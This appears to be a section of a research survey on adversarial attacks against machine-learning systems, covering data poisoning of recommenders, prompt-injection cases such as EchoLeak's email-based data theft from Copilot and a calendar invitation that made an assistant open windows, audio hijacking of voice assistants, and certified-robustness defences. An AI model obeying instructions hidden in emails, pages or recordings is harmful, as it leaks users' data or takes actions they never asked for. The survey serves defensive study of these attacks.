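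Adversarial training needs a program that can find strong attacks automatically. Gradient-based programs do this well for images, but Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than programs do, so developers mostly train against attacks they already know.

The same difficulty also hampers attackers. Gibberish optimised with a language model's weights raised a product's ranking less than ordinary persuasive writing did. Discrete input makes some defences harder to build, but systems with continuous input are no safer. A speech waveform, for example, consists of numbers that can be changed slightly, like pixels, and Carlini and Wagner's altered recordings succeeded in all 1,000 attempts.

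### Learning from strangers and obeying them

An image classifier is normally fully trained before people use it, but many recommenders cannot serve a new user until they have learned from that person's behaviour. This is why Zhang, Cao and their co-authors concentrate on attacks through training data. An operator can't avoid these attacks by training only on vetted records, because the system is supposed to learn the behaviour of strangers. Odd records aren't necessarily malicious either, since people buy gifts that don't match their own tastes and click on things by accident.

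Outsiders can supply some of the data that these systems learn from or save. This explains the attacks with fake ratings and likes well, and it also applies to translators trained on web pages and assistants that save notes from a link. Image classifiers have the same weakness, because developers also collect training pictures from the web. This weakness doesn't explain EchoLeak, which used an email to steal data from Copilot without changing anything the model had learned.

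EchoLeak worked because Copilot's model received instructions and data in the same sequence of tokens. A classifier that can only choose between "cat" and "dog" has no instructions for a picture to replace, and the worst it can do is choose the wrong label. An attacker has far more to gain from a model that can open windows or send email. Mixing instructions and data also explains why the translator answered questions, and partly explains how hidden instructions raised a product's ranking. It plays no part in attacks that use false ratings or shuffled letters.

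Combining sound and text in one model has extended this weakness to voice assistants. Chen and colleagues say their AudioHijack attack differs from older attacks on speech recognisers because the attacker controls only part of the input but tries to determine the whole response. Older ultrasound attacks worked because the assistant was supposed to obey spoken commands and couldn't tell who had given them, so they didn't depend on a shared channel in this sense.

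### Errors that people dispute or cannot see

It is harder to tell when a chatbot or recommender system has failed than when an image classifier has. A classifier that labels a panda "gibbon" is wrong, but a chatbot that repeats a false claim with a warning has not clearly failed. NewsGuard counted such answers as failures, but Alyukov and colleagues objected. A recommendation has no correct answer to compare it with, and a feed full of Georgescu's videos might have been what some viewers wanted.

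Researchers often ask another language model to judge whether outputs are harmful. Rando and colleagues warn that these judges may count any answer other than a refusal as harmful, even if its content is harmless. They can also make a defence look more effective than it is. If a developer filters outputs with a program similar to the judge, the filter will remove the answers the judge would have caught and leave the ones it would miss. The defence then gets a nearly perfect score even though some harmful answers get through.

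But many of the most serious outcomes are easy to recognise. An assistant has clearly gone wrong if it opens the windows because of a calendar invitation or transfers $5,000 that the user never mentioned. Testing is therefore easier when an attack leads to an action rather than an opinion.

Personalisation also hides attacks from researchers and regulators more than from the operator. Anyone can give the same photograph to a classifier and check the label, but an outsider can't see what millions of people found in their feeds. Employees often can, and Zhang, Cao and their co-authors cite a 2021 *Guardian* report that Facebook employees had found more than 30 cases of political manipulation, involving 25 countries. Personalisation is a good explanation for the gaps in the evidence about TikTok, but it doesn't explain why TikTok missed accounts that outside researchers found.

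### What a certificate can promise about a sentence

A certificate that no permitted change will alter an image's classification is useful because the changed image still shows the same thing, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Suppose a program sorts medicine labels into "suitable for children" and "unsuitable", and its answer for "This medicine is not safe for children" is certified against any one-word change. Deleting "not" is such a change, so the certificate guarantees that the program will wrongly classify "This medicine is safe for children" as unsuitable. The certificate also doesn't cover "Keep away from anyone under twelve", which means much the same as the original but shares almost no words with it.

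Researchers can't add slight numerical noise to words, so they have adapted randomised smoothing to text in other ways. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random parts of the text. It measures the size of an attack by edit distance, the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one text into another. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with words of similar meaning. Both methods certify a single label for a text, whereas a translator or chatbot produces a sequence of words.

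The guarantees still cover only small changes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certified programs that detect harmful requests. The guarantee for a detector based on GPT-4o covered changes to 2.02 tokens on average. When the attacker could change only a section at the end, the guarantee for a detector based on Llama-3-8B covered 6.41 tokens. An attacker who writes an email or web page can control thousands of tokens.

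The same team also attacked several defences. Most filters and safety reminders that involved no randomness withstood nearly 0% of attacks by an attacker with full access. Defences that changed the text at random seemed to withstand more than 60% of attacks that added 20 tokens. The team distrusts that figure, because 20 tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, and the randomness may only have confused the search for an attack. In another test, the search succeeded 88% of the time without gradients and 42.7% with them, so a researcher who used gradients, the standard method for images, would have greatly overrated the defence.

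Certifying a model against poisoning is also harder when the output is a sentence. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so separate guarantees for each word don't add up to a guarantee for the sentence. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) addresses this by distinguishing a guarantee that poisoning won't change the text at all from a guarantee that it won't produce a particular harmful text, which is often what matters.

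Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate part of the data, vote on the word after "mix the bleach with". Sixty choose "water", 30 choose "soap" and 10 choose "ammonia", which produces a toxic gas when mixed with bleach. If each poisoned record can switch one vote, 14 poisoned records can't change the winning word, and 24 can't make it "ammonia". The guarantee against "ammonia" therefore holds against a larger attack than the guarantee against any change.

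With this approach, Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's requests to use tools against an attacker who alters up to 0.5% of the dataset. In another test, they could guarantee the first eight tokens of a reply. Voting also reduced the success rate of actual backdoor attacks from 40–48% to less than 6%. But the system is slow because many models have to process every request. The work also covers only later training stages, not a language model's initial training, which uses much more text.

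### Advantages on the defender's side

Attacks on speech recognition often fail when the attacker can't inspect the recogniser. In *SoK*'s experiments, attacks failed to transfer even between models with the same design, data and random seed, because small variations in how graphics processors carry out calculations had led the models to learn different boundaries. *Watch What You Pretrain For* suggests that attacks fail to transfer partly because the attacker is aiming for an exact transcript. With a vocabulary of 170,000 words, there are about 10²⁶ possible five-word transcripts, compared with ten possible labels in a common image test.

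Recent results on whether attacks transfer between speech recognisers are mixed. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) tested four attacks prepared on recognisers that align letters with short slices of sound, as DeepSpeech does. The attacks left the error rate of Whisper's small model within about 1.5 percentage points of normal. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) prepared recordings on the same Whisper model and reports that they also disrupted other sizes of Whisper and recognisers of the DeepSpeech type. In one configuration, the word error rate was 75.43%, while human listeners got 5.47% of the words wrong. These attacks tried to spoil the transcript, which is easier than producing a chosen sentence. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* reports that five out of ten chosen commands transferred at a moderate level of noise.

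A company that starts from a public model gets little protection from keeping its weights secret. *SoK* raised this possibility in 2020, because one of the few attacks that transferred had probably hit a fine-tuned version of the model it was prepared on. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports that attacks prepared on a public speech model worked on private fine-tuned versions almost as well as attacks made with full access.

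Peters and Martins found that machine translation systems have become better at handling ordinary mistakes, but tests with random typos are weaker evidence of how well they handle errors an attacker chooses.

Operators can also limit how many queries people send. According to *SoK*, attacks that learn about a speech recogniser only from its answers may need hundreds of thousands of queries for a single recording, and most services charge for each query. At a tenth of a cent each, 300,000 queries would cost $300, and an operator could easily notice them. Some attacks that exploit how recognisers process sound need fewer than 15 queries, but they hadn't produced a chosen transcript from clear-sounding audio. Query limits don't help against a stranger who sends a single email to each victim. In that case, it helps to limit what the assistant may do without asking.

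### Flaws that operators can repair at the source

Some of the attacks would work even on a model that interpreted its input perfectly. A laser can send a smart speaker a normal command, so the microphone needs fixing, not the model. False ratings would distort even a perfect recommender's results if it treated them as genuine, and a translation model can't learn the right word for "immigrant" from examples that are mostly false. Operators can counter false data by limiting what they accept from accounts and websites, without redesigning the model.

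Other attacks depend on how the model reads its input. The calendar invitation that opened the windows arrived by the normal route with ordinary words in its title. AudioHijack's recordings are legitimate files with a slight echo. Simple cleaning may sometimes help. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) suggests that removing high frequencies could protect Whisper from sounds that suppress part of a transcript. However, Carlini and Wagner designed an attack to survive compression, and an attacker might do the same with this filter. For assistants, designs such as CaMeL limit the harm the model's weakness can cause without fixing it.

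In a few cases, developers need to both restrict what a system can do and improve how it judges the text it reads. Microsoft could have removed Tay's "repeat after me" function in minutes, but a chatbot that searches the web also has to judge whether a page is reliable. Refusing to save notes from links protects an assistant from attacks through "Summarize with AI" buttons, but a hidden sentence in a product description can still manipulate it.

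Organised volunteers are harder to deal with than any of these. TikTok can remove accounts that a program controls, but many of the accounts that promoted Georgescu belonged to real people who wanted him to win. If TikTok gave less weight to everyone who liked the same videos at the same time, it would also give less weight to fans who like a singer's new song when it comes out.
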